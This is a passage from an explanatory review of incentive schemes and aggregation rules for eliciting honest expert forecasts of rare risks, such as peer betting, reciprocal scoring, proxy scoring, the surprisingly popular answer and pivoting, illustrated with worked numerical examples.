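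Suppose staff answer the accident question and also forecast whether the company will have a fire this year. Yes-thinkers put the chance at 60% and no-thinkers at 30%. The organiser bases half of each person's pay on their own forecast and half on the forecasts of people who gave the same answer. Under the usual 100-dollar rule, a yes-thinker expects a 60% forecast to earn 76 dollars and a 30% forecast to earn 67. She therefore expects 76 dollars if she answers yes, but only 71.50 if she answers no, because half her pay would then depend on forecasts she considers wrong. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior, but respondents must believe that people who share their answer to the accident question also make the best forecasts of the fire. If yes-thinkers and no-thinkers agreed about the fire, a false answer wouldn't reduce expected pay.

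Choosing the second question is hard, as Zawojska and Krawczyk found when they used choice-matching in Warsaw in 2022 to estimate how much residents would pay for new solar panels. Their second question asked how much of 1,000 zloty each person would give to reforestation, and the actual donation depended on the answers of people who had stated a similar value for the panels. Lehmann reports that only 54% of participants believed that people who would pay more for panels would also give more for trees, and 25% believed they would give less. A resident who wanted both panels and trees, but thought that other solar enthusiasts cared little for forests, had a reason to understate her interest in the panels. Participants could also keep whatever they didn't donate, which created another reason to misreport. Someone who wanted to maximise total donations could state a low value for the panels,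 raise the average donation in a group that would otherwise give little, and then donate the money she received.

Experts on rare disasters could disagree about a second question in the same way. One engineer may see reports of a run of small faults as a warning, while another sees them as evidence that inspections work. The organiser would then learn little from their forecasts of next year's fault count about which of them expects an accident.

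### Betting on the share of yes answers

In a Bayesian market, which the economist Aurélien Baillon introduced in 2017, people answer yes by buying an asset the organiser offers and no by selling it. As Lehmann describes it, the asset will be worth the share of respondents who buy it, so it pays 60 cents if 60% buy. In the accident example, yes-thinkers expect the asset to be worth 50 cents and no-thinkers expect 33, so at any price in between, yes-thinkers buy and no-thinkers sell. If the price is 20 cents, both want to buy and the organiser learns nothing. He can draw the price at random, or choose it if he can guess the common prior.

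Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, set the price at the share of yes answers that everyone expected beforehand. The rule fits on one line:

payment for yes = scale × (actual yes rate − expected yes rate)

Anyone who answers no receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Before forming an opinion, the accident staff expect 40% yes answers, halfway between 60% in the risky world and 20% in the safe one. With a scale of 100 dollars, a yes earns 20 dollars in the risky world and loses 20 in the safe one. A yes-thinker considers the risky world three times as likely as the safe one, so she expects to gain 10 dollars by answering yes and lose 10 by answering no. A no-thinker expects to gain 6.67 dollars by answering no.

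Under peer betting, the incentive to be honest also weakens more slowly than under peer prediction as opinions become less informative. If the gap between what yes-thinkers and no-thinkers expect shrinks to a tenth, a lie costs about a tenth as much under peer betting, but only a hundredth as much under the squared-error rule. Baillon and colleagues also calculate how much effort the bet can motivate. A staff member who hasn't yet thought about accidents has a 40% chance of becoming a yes-thinker and expecting 10 dollars, and a 60% chance of becoming a no-thinker and expecting 6.67 dollars. Forming an opinion is therefore worth 8 dollars to her, and she'll do it if she values the effort it takes at less than that.

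Peer betting requires only one question, and respondents don't need a full common prior. They may disagree about how widely the yes rate could vary, but they and the organiser must agree on its expected value. Baillon and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They suggest using 50% if the question is new and nobody has reason to favour either answer. Otherwise the organiser can use the rate from an earlier survey or announce an estimate. None of these would help the optimistic yes-thinker, because she now expects 40% yes answers, which is exactly the price, and so has no reason to prefer the truthful answer.

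The organiser cancels all bets if everyone gives the same answer, which prevents a group from winning by unanimously saying yes. But if 99 out of 100 people say yes, each of them gains 59 dollars, and they could easily refund the dissenter's 59-dollar loss. The proof also assumes an infinitely large group, so that no one's own answer affects the rate. In a panel of five, one answer moves the rate by 20 percentage points. The organiser could reduce this problem by calculating each person's rate from the other four people's answers.

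Experts with different priors can be given an incentive to answer honestly if there are several similar items to judge. In *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, Baillon and Xu (2021) let each person bet on whether the item she has examined will get a higher or lower rating than another item from the same collection. A winning bet earns a fixed prize, so she only has to choose the more likely outcome, and her attitude to risk doesn't matter. The scheme needs at least four people, two for each of two items.

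Suppose the company runs twenty similar plants, and the optimist inspects one and finds a fault. She started with a 25% chance that any given plant is risky, and she now raises it to 50% for this one. Whatever her colleagues believed at the start, she now expects this plant to get more yes answers than another plant, so she bets that it will. The method requires that she had no reason beforehand to think one plant riskier than another, so it is of little use for a pandemic or a new technology that has no comparable cases.

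### From yes or no to a probability

The organiser of a risk survey wants to know whether an expert thinks a risk is 2% or 10%, but most of these schemes only let experts choose from a short list. They count people who gave the same answer or check whether two people agree. If experts can enter any number, hardly any answers will match. In Lehmann's example, a rule pays people for matching answers, so two people who write 8% and 9% earn nothing even though they almost agree.

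The simplest solution is to divide the scale into ranges, or bins. If one bin covers everything below 1%, experts who believe 0.9% and 0.001% are counted as agreeing, although their estimates differ by a factor of 900. Narrower bins separate them, but each bin then has fewer people and the experts must make more predictions. Most formulas also ignore the order of the bins. Zhou and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum in 2019 to score experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices, and Lehmann found an odd pattern in the scores for oil in Australia. Forecasts of a rise of 11% to 25% or of 51% or more scored well, but those in between had negative scores. He takes this as a sign that the respondents didn't meet the scheme's assumptions.

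An organiser can instead keep the yes/no format and repeat the question with different thresholds. Lehmann imagines asking whether the probability of a major crisis caused by AI this century is at least 1%, at least 2% and so on, with a separate Bayesian market for each of 100 questions, which he considers extremely cumbersome. He cites an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues in which people took twice as long to state beliefs through lists of yes/no choices as through other formats, such as text boxes, and dropped out more often. Asking about five thresholds would be manageable, but it gives the organiser no more detail than six bins.

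As with the Bayesian truth serum, a threshold question can reward a false answer from someone whose belief lies near the threshold. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses what happens when the private signal can be any number, including under the robust truth serum. In equilibrium, respondents say yes above some cut-off and no below it, but the cut-off depends on their beliefs about one another and may differ from the threshold in the question. If an organiser asks whether a risk is at least 5%, people who believe it is 7% may earn more by answering no, and the organiser would misread their answers as estimates below 5%. Adding more thresholds doesn't remove this error, because it can occur at each of them.

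Some schemes accept continuous answers directly. Miller and colleagues extend peer prediction to continuous signals, but the organiser still has to know the prior. Radanovic and Faltings's divergence-based scheme removes that requirement if the respondents' prior is smooth enough, for example a bell curve. Under this scheme, each expert has to give her own estimate and also describe how her colleagues' estimates are spread over the whole scale. That is hard for someone who already struggles to tell 1% from 0.1%, and Lehmann lists no empirical test of the scheme.

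Lehmann considers choice-matching more intuitive than the Bayesian truth serum and Bayesian markets easier to explain than peer prediction. But participants in the Warsaw study reported understanding the survey less well with choice-matching than without it, and peer betting had the same effect in one of its trials.

| Scheme | Smallest panel | Type of answer | Common prior | Can the organiser explain it? |
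|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | Large; exact size depends on the prior | Categories | Yes, but he needn't know it | Hardly; he usually makes only an honesty claim |
| Peer prediction | 3 in the basic model | Categories; continuous in an extension | Yes, and he must know it | The idea, but not the calculation |
| Robust truth serum | 3 | Yes/no | Yes, but he needn't know it | With difficulty |
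| Extension to several answers | 3 | Categories | Yes, plus the self-predicting assumption | With difficulty |
| Peer Truth Serum | 2 per round | Categories | Yes, close to the published shares | Yes, as a larger prize for matching on a rare answer |
| Divergence-based truth serum | Small | Categories; continuous if the prior is smooth | No, according to Lehmann | The idea of consistency, but not the formula |
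| Choice-matching | Several people per answer | Categories | Shared view of how the two questions are related | Yes, in outline |
| Bayesian market | Large enough that one trade barely moves the share | Yes/no | Yes, but he needn't know it exactly | Yes, as buying or selling |
| Peer betting | Proof assumes a very large group | Yes/no | Only a shared expected yes rate, which he must know | Yes, in full |
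| Bets between similar items | 4 | Yes/no | No, but each person must expect the same of all items beforehand | Yes, in full |

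## Scoring forecasts against what other forecasters say

Reciprocal scoring pays an expert more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. Experts can enter any probability, and an organiser can explain the rule in a sentence. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each expert gives a single number, which has to serve as both her own estimate and her prediction of what other people will say, but her pay depends only on how accurate it is as a prediction.

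### How two groups score each other

Suppose twelve engineers are estimating the chance of a serious accident. The organiser randomly assigns them to two groups and keeps the groups apart. Each engineer submits an estimate, and the organiser pays them according to how close it is to the other group's median. If the payment starts at 100 dollars and falls by 20 cents per squared percentage point of difference, an engineer who says 8% when the other group's median is 5% receives 98.20 dollars. In the variant Lehmann describes, the organiser compares the two medians and rewards each group as a whole.

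Under this formula, an engineer earns the most on average by reporting what she expects the other group's median to be. Reporting her own belief is therefore her best choice only if she expects the median to match it.

Karger and colleagues' model meets this condition by assumption. Each forecaster starts out considering every possible value equally plausible, then gets one noisy but unbiased reading of the truth. So her reading is her best guess of both the truth and the others' average.

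The condition fails when people start from a shared opinion. For example, experts might consider a technology equally likely to be dangerous or safe until each looks at her own evidence. Those who find something worrying then put the probability of danger at 70%, and those who are reassured put it at 30%. In a large group of honest experts, the median will be 70% if the technology is dangerous, because most of them will be worried, and 30% if it is safe. A worried expert therefore expects a median of 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%, so she scores best by reporting 58% rather than the 70% she believes. Her colleagues can do the same calculation, which changes the median she should expect.

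| What she assumes the others report | Best report if worried | Best report if reassured |
|---|---|---|
| Their true beliefs, 70% or 30% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| 58% or 42% | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| 53.2% or 46.8% | 51.3% | 48.7% |

Each further step brings the two reports closer together. If the experts care only about the reward, they keep adjusting until everyone reports the same number, and the organiser then learns nothing from their evidence. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters also want to be right for its own sake. If these experts cared as much about being right as about the reward, they would settle at 62.5% and 37.5% instead of converging.

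### Someone who knows more than the rest

The effect is larger for someone with unusual information. Suppose everyone believes the chance of an accident is 5%, until one engineer sees an unpublished test result that raises her estimate to 20%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the other group has also learned of the result, in which case its median will be 20%, and otherwise it will be 5%.

| Her report | Expected payment |
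|---|---|
| 20%, her true belief | 59.50 |
| 6.5%, the median she expects | 95.95 |
| 5%, as if she had never seen the result | 95.50 |

Reporting honestly costs her more than 36 dollars, while ignoring the test result costs her 45 cents. An organiser who wants to hear about hidden dangers would therefore be paying her to withhold what she knows.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the test result, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, compared with 53% for a team of six. Anyone who finds it also has to convince the team, because the median won't move if five of the 50 know about it and keep it to themselves. This approach works for facts that a diligent stranger could discover, such as an article in a foreign language, but not for what an engineer knows only because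 she works at the plant.

Forecasters who are scored against each other may also skip the research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They win whether they all enter zero, a figure from a quick search, or the result of serious modelling. If one of them always does the modelling and the others know it, they have to do it too. But this argument depends on a single dissenter being able to deny everyone the prize. When pay depends on the group's median, one conscientious member barely affects it, so the others can safely ignore her. For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues also suggest choosing people with good track records, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and hiding who is on which team so that friends can't agree on a number.

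### Using the average forecast as a stand-in for the truth

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, had already proposed replacing the missing outcome with a stand-in, or proxy, calculated from everyone's forecasts:

score = 1 − (her forecast − proxy)²

Honesty provably gives the highest expected score if, and only if, the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average, though it can be wrong on any particular question.

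A simple average is often too close to 50%. In their example, a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private and see heads, so each forecasts a 68% chance of heads on the next toss. Somebody who knew about both tosses would say 76%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore push the average m away from 50%:

proxy = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

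This adjustment turns an average of 70% into 84%. For a rare disaster, it can do harm by turning an average of 5% into 0.3%. An expert who believes 5% and knows the formula would then earn more by reporting 0.3%. The right adjustment depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both people had watched the same toss, 68% would be correct and the organiser should leave the average unadjusted. Experts who have read the same papers are probably closer to that case, but an organiser can't easily tell how close.

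Scoring against even an unadjusted average gives the engineer with the secret test result the same reason to hide it. The main practical difference from reciprocal scoring is that the average includes her own forecast unless the organiser leaves it out, which matters in a small panel.

Witkowski and colleagues tested how well proxy scores identify good forecasters, using 98 questions answered by 426 people in the Good Judgment Project, which produced geopolitical forecasts for the US intelligence community. For pairs of people who had answered many of the same questions, they checked whether the one who scored better on 30 questions was also more accurate on 30 others. They estimate that proxy scores picked the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, presumably because scores based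 on so few outcomes depend heavily on luck. They calculated the proxy scores after the tournament, so they couldn't observe whether people distort their forecasts when the proxy determines their pay. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* applies the same idea to language models and finds that proxy scores correlate strongly with scores based on outcomes.

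### What happened when people were paid this way

Karger and colleagues ran that kind of experiment in June 2021. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed or failed basic checks. Each participant forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, they gave a middle estimate and four other figures to show their uncertainty.

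Karger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three reward schemes. One group competed for five $100 prizes based on accuracy, another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery for the prizes. Superforecasters are people who ranked in roughly the top 2% in several forecasting tournaments. The 17 on this panel were a separate team, so participants weren't predicting one another's forecasts as they would under full reciprocal scoring.

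The table gives median errors in standard deviations, with the control group's mean set at zero. Lower numbers are better.

| Reward | People | Error of middle estimate | Error across all five figures | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
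| Superforecasters themselves | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, the people Karger and colleagues scored against the superforecasters did as well as those scored against reality (p = 0.40) and clearly better than the control group (p = 0.001). On the second measure, they did somewhat worse than those scored against reality (p = 0.03). That difference may not mean much, because the second measure adds up the squared distance of all five figures from the truth, which favours people who give narrow ranges, whether or not their confidence is justified. The group scored against reality, which was paid for accuracy, gave a narrower typical range on eight of the ten questions and the same range on the other two.

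The experiment is good evidence that rewarding people for matching skilled forecasters makes them try harder, but much weaker evidence that it makes experts reveal what only they know. Participants had little private information about oil prices or the weather in Sydney, and Karger and colleagues gave them links to the relevant data. They also told participants that superforecasters were very accurate, so trying to match the panel was nearly the same as trying to be accurate. Lehmann considers the design closer to proxy scoring for this reason, and adds that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding.

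Karger and colleagues' second study did use two groups that predicted each other's estimates. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody can check most of those answers. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, and both ranked first the combination of a mask mandate, free masks, and a three-week stay-at-home order.

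Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when people earn money by agreeing. Karger and colleagues could check one figure, the predicted number of deaths without a sudden change of policy. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Afterwards, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they sometimes hadn't, with an average difference of 15%. Seven of the 19 had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's "even if it was objectively inaccurate", and three thought they had information the other team lacked. Some forecasters, then, misreported their beliefs for the reasons the theory predicts. The forecasters were volunteers with a reputation for accuracy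 and nothing obvious to gain from a particular answer.

Lehmann also reports a test on low-probability events, which Atanasov and colleagues published in 2025. Proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than simply asking did, and about as accurate as scoring by squared error against the outcome. This is encouraging because an organiser who waits for rare events will nearly always see nothing happen, while a proxy lets him distinguish a 1% forecast from a 5% one straight away. But a squared-error proxy, like the ordinary rule, barely penalises an expert for rounding a 1% risk down to zero. Some of the improvement may also come simply from forecasters knowing that somebody will score their answers.

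### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock, Karger and Atanasov proposed reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival, where ordinary tournaments give feedback too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute used the method that year in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, considered 59 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them.

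The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward forecasters for accuracy, so for the long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded them for predicting what others would say. It also awarded prizes for well-argued written explanations, which gave forecasters a reason to share information that reciprocal scoring alone would encourage them to withhold.

The AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring their estimates closer. The superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring gave an even lower median, 0.088%. According to the institute, there is some evidence that people who predict other forecasters well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for distant ones. The institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's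 near-term questions and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI, so the results give no clear reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

Critics objected that the forecasts clustered around figures the participants had already read. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from zero to 10%. A participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% suspected that many others had taken 10% as the most pessimistic estimate available and didn't want to go above it. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had borrowed a published model and inserted their own numbers.

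An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied in a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the experts mostly had settled views already and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so the framing of a question should affect them less than it affects the public. The superforecasters had the same list and still gave a median far below 5%, which partly supports this argument. The difference between the groups may also come from who took part. Among the experts, 42% had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

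Reciprocal scoring makes the objection harder to dismiss, because it gives forecasters a reason to stay near published figures even if those figures don't change their minds. A forecaster who has to predict strangers' answers, and knows they have all read the same list of figures, can hardly do better than choose a number close to the ones listed. If she also reports that number as her own belief to save effort, the organiser can't tell whether she was persuaded, careless or trying to win the prize. The organiser could reduce this problem by collecting a first set of estimates before showing anyone earlier figures.

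### Questions about what a panel will say

Some questions in LEAP, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, ask what the panel itself will say in the future. One describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asks what percentage of panellists in 2030 will choose each scenario as the best match for what has happened. By then the panellists will have lived through those years, so their answers should be a better substitute for the truth than forecasts other people make today. The institute can also score forecasts against those answers even if people still disagree about how fast progress has been.

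The 23% figure came from this question. The institute's report first gave it as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario by 2030, while a footnote called it the probability that panellists would choose that scenario. The survey had asked for neither, and the institute corrected the text after readers pointed this out.

The share of panellists an expert predicts will choose "rapid" can differ widely from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she thinks that 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 15% will choose it if it isn't. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, she expects a share of 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 15, or 30%. With the same view of her colleagues, a predicted share of 23% would imply a chance of only about 11%. An expert who thinks panellists are less likely to choose "rapid" in either case could predict 23%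 while giving rapid progress a much higher chance than 11%.

Correcting the report couldn't fix any answers based on a misreading of the question. The question took up more than three pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had answered as if it asked for the probability of rapid progress. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% probably mixes two kinds of answer. Critics suggested asking each expert for two separate numbers, one for what she believes about AI and one for what she believes about the panel.

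## Using second-order predictions to correct and weight the group estimate

An organiser who trusts every answer from a panel still has to turn them into one estimate. Some rules for doing this with second-order predictions choose between answers such as yes and no, while others combine probabilities.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city there. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. People who voted yes predicted that almost everyone would agree with them, while those who voted no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for yes was therefore higher than the actual share of yes votes, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular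 answer because it was more common than predicted. This is the same comparison as in the information score, but here the organiser uses it to choose an answer.

Prelec and colleagues use a biased coin to explain why this works. Suppose 60% of people would say yes, Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, if it were not, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know these figures but not which case is real, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share is 60%, which is lower than predicted. A majority vote can't distinguish the two cases because most people say yes in both.

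Asking voters how confident they are doesn't solve the problem either. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). For Philadelphia, people start with odds of 7 to 5 in favour of yes, and 95% would vote yes if the answer were yes, compared with 67% if it were no. For Columbia, they start with odds of 2 to 1 against yes, and 67% would vote yes if the answer were yes, compared with 17% if it were no.

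| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, so no formula that uses only those can get both right. The predictions differ because people who vote on the Philadelphia question know that many would say yes even if the statement were false.

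Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups each judged 50 statements about state capitals, another group answered 80 general-knowledge questions, and dermatologists classified 80 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Art professionals and laypeople each judged the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

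The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. For 81% of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a split between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When the predicted split is close to even, the surprisingly popular answer is nearly always the majority answer.

The art study most closely resembles a survey of rare risks. Respondents judged whether each work was worth more than $30,000, and they knew that few works are. Experts on rare disasters similarly all know that such disasters hardly ever happen. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as worth more than $30,000 from 50% to about 25%.

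But the rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have. If an organiser asks whether a serious accident will happen, the best answer is no whether the risk is 5% or 0.05%. To tell these risks apart, the organiser has to ask about a threshold, such as whether the risk is above 5%, or use a method that combines probabilities.

### Why an average counts shared information too often

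Suppose a large group of engineers is estimating the chance that an emergency valve will fail when needed. All of them have read a public report that puts the chance at 2%. Half have also tested some valves themselves, and each tester gives her own results as much weight as the report. The testers' results vary but average 18%.

Engineers who have only read the report say 2%. Somebody who could see all the test results would say about 18%, because the combined tests contain far more evidence than one report. The testers' estimates average 10%, halfway between these two figures, so the average for the whole group is 6%. The report's 2% has three quarters of the weight in the group's average because every engineer has used the report. Adding more engineers doesn't help if they have read the same report.

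This is the shared-information problem, and giving testers more weight only partly solves it. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight on a forecast applies to both its shared and its private parts, so a heavier weight on a tester also counts the report again. It also notes that averages can do well when forecasters share most of their information. *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* (2002) addressed this problem by using a separate coordination game to identify what everyone knew, so that the organiser could subtract it.

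### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, replaced the game with a single question. Each person gives her own estimate and predicts the average estimate of the others. Their method, pivoting, moves the group's average away from the average prediction:

corrected estimate = average estimate + k × (average estimate − average prediction)

In the valve example, an engineer who has only read the report predicts that the group's average estimate will be 2%, since she has no reason to expect the tests to come out higher or lower. A typical tester believes the risk is 10%, so she expects other testers' results to average 10% and their estimates, which also draw on the report, to average 6%. Half the group are testers and the rest estimate 2%, so she predicts a group average of 4%. The average prediction across the group is 3%.

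The group's average of 6% is 3 points above that, and the right value of k is 4, which gives 6 + 4 × 3 = 18%. In general, k should be 1 divided by the product of the share of people with private evidence and the weight they give it, both of which are one half here.

The organiser knows neither number. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot sets k at 1, which is correct if everyone has private evidence and nobody relies on shared information, and gives 9% for the valves. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues that this corrects too little and sets k at 2, which gives 12%. He proves that in a large group that fits the model, 2 is the highest value that never produces a larger expected squared error than the simple average, whatever the makeup of the group. If the organiser considers every possible share and weight equally likely, the neutral pivot has a 94% chance of coming closer to the best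 estimate than the minimal pivot, and still corrects too little 85% of the time. In real panels, some shares and weights may be more likely than others.

The correction relies on people predicting their colleagues' average estimate without bias. If engineers underestimate that average by one point, the neutral pivot adds two points to the final estimate.

### Four methods on one panel

Five engineers estimate the chance of a serious accident and predict the average of the others' estimates.

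| Engineer | Own estimate | Prediction of the others' average | Gap | Gap-based weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| B | 5% | 4% | 1 | 10% |
| C | 5% | 4% | 1 | 10% |
| D | 12% | 9% | 3 | 30% |
| E | 14% | 9% | 5 | 50% |
| Average | 8% | 6% | | |

The median is 5% and the average is 8%. The minimal pivot gives 8 + (8 − 6) = 10%, and the neutral pivot gives 12%.

#### Weighting by the gap

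Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use the distance between a person's own estimate and her prediction of the others' average to set her expertise weight:

weight = her gap / sum of everyone's gaps

The reasoning is that people expect others to agree with them unless they have strong evidence that others lack. In the model, the gap between a person's own estimate and their prediction of others' estimates is proportional to how far private evidence has moved them from the common prior. Engineer A gets no weight and E gets half, so the estimate is 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 14 = 11.6%. Martinie and colleagues claim only that better-informed people can expect larger weights, not that the method beats an average on every question.

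A large gap may also come from someone who is honestly mistaken and thinks everyone else is wrong. Suppose a sixth engineer says 60% and predicts that the others will average 8%. Her gap is 52 points, while the other five engineers' gaps total 10, so the weighted estimate jumps from 11.6% to 52%. The simple average rises to 17%, the neutral pivot to 37%, and the median only to 8.5%.

For small risks, the formula also gives more weight to alarming evidence than to reassuring evidence. Suppose two people both predict an average of 1%, but one estimates the risk at 5% and the other at 0.01%. Their gaps are 4 and 0.99 percentage points, so the first person gets about four times the weight, even though the second person's estimate differs from 1% by a factor of 100 and the first's by only a factor of 5.

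#### The weights of Palley and Satopää

Palley and Satopää, in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (2023), also use a weighted average:

estimate = sum over all respondents of weight × own estimate

Rilling explains that the weights are designed so that, if people reported perfectly, the result would equal the estimate of someone who had seen all the evidence. This is more ambitious than giving informed people more weight. In the valve example, the testers average 10%, and the right answer is 18%. If all testers have the same weight, the only way to reach 18% is to give them a total weight of 2 and the other engineers a total of −1, because 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18. The negative weight removes the extra copies of the report. The organiser has to estimate the weights from people's answers, which Rilling considers harder than calculating a minimal pivot.

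#### Peker's method

Peker's 2023 method, the surprising overshoot, looks for the place of the truth among the estimates. An engineer who happened to believe the valves' true failure rate of 18% would expect testers to average 10% and the whole group to average 6%, which is exactly right. Engineers with higher estimates would predict too high an average, and those with lower estimates too low. The share of predictions above the actual average therefore shows what share of the estimates lie above the truth:

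estimate = the value at position (1 − share of predictions above the actual average) in the ordered estimates

On the panel of five, D and E predict 9%, above the actual average of 8%. Two fifths of the predictions overshoot, so the organiser looks 60% of the way up the list. With Peker's rule for finite groups, he takes the fourth of the five estimates, 12%. If D had predicted 8%, only one prediction would have overshot and the result would have been 14%, whereas the minimal pivot would have moved only from 10% to 10.2%. The method also can't go beyond the highest estimate on the panel, even if everyone has given the shared information too much weight.

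### Recovering the truth from beliefs about beliefs

Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026) prove a more general result in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*. With enough respondents, an organiser can work out which of several possible states of the world is real without knowing the common prior or what evidence people have seen. The organiser needs everyone's probabilities, plus predictions of the group's average probability from a few people, at least as many as there are possible states.

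In the earlier example, a technology worries 70% of experts if it is dangerous and 30% if it is safe, and the experts share a 10% prior for danger. A worried expert puts the probability of danger at 20.6% and a reassured one at 4.5%. If the technology is dangerous, the average probability across a large group is 15.8%.

The organiser asks a worried and a reassured expert to predict that average, and they answer 10.68% and 9.65%. Each prediction is a mixture of the average the expert would expect if the technology were dangerous, D, and the average she would expect if it were safe, S:

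0.206 × D + 0.794 × S = 10.68

0.045 × D + 0.955 × S = 9.65

The solution is about 15.8% for D and 9.4% for S. The observed average is 15.8%, which matches the value for D, so the technology is dangerous, even though no expert puts the probability of danger above 21%.

The calculation is sensitive to small changes in the predictions, because the two are only about one percentage point apart. If the worried expert had predicted 12% instead of 10.68%, the solution would have been 23.6% for D and 9.0% for S. The observed 15.8% is closer to 9.0%, so the organiser would have declared the technology safe. Chen and colleagues show how to combine predictions from many people using linear regression, which averages out individual mistakes. Their result also holds when individuals make large errors, provided the errors in the group as a whole aren't too large.

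They also assume that, given the true state, most people's evidence is nearly independent of most other people's. Chen and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when everyone relies on the same few noisy news sources. If a widely read study is wrong, the error appears in everyone's beliefs, and adding respondents does not remove it.

Chen and colleagues tested the procedure by asking people to forecast price ranges for NFTs (digital collectibles). The procedure did better than both majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. They also compare it with a rule by Wilkening, Martinie and Howe that chooses the "surprisingly confident" answer, the one whose average probability is higher than people predicted. The surprisingly popular and surprisingly confident rules come with a guarantee only when there are two possible states.

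These procedures identify a state of the world rather than produce a probability. They are better suited to determining, for example, whether a design has a hidden flaw than to estimating how likely an accident is, since an accident may depend on chance events that nobody has evidence about yet.

An organiser with detailed records of his experts may not need second-order predictions. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, give an example with three equally common types of patient. One doctor gives the first two types a 30% risk and the third 70%, and another gives the first type 10% and the other two 60%. If both doctors' forecasts match the actual frequencies, the first type's risk is 10% and the first two types average 30%, so the second type's risk must be 50%. An organiser could do this for disasters only if he knew how each expert's forecasts varied across many comparable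 cases.

### Collective revelation: asking how far new evidence would move an expert

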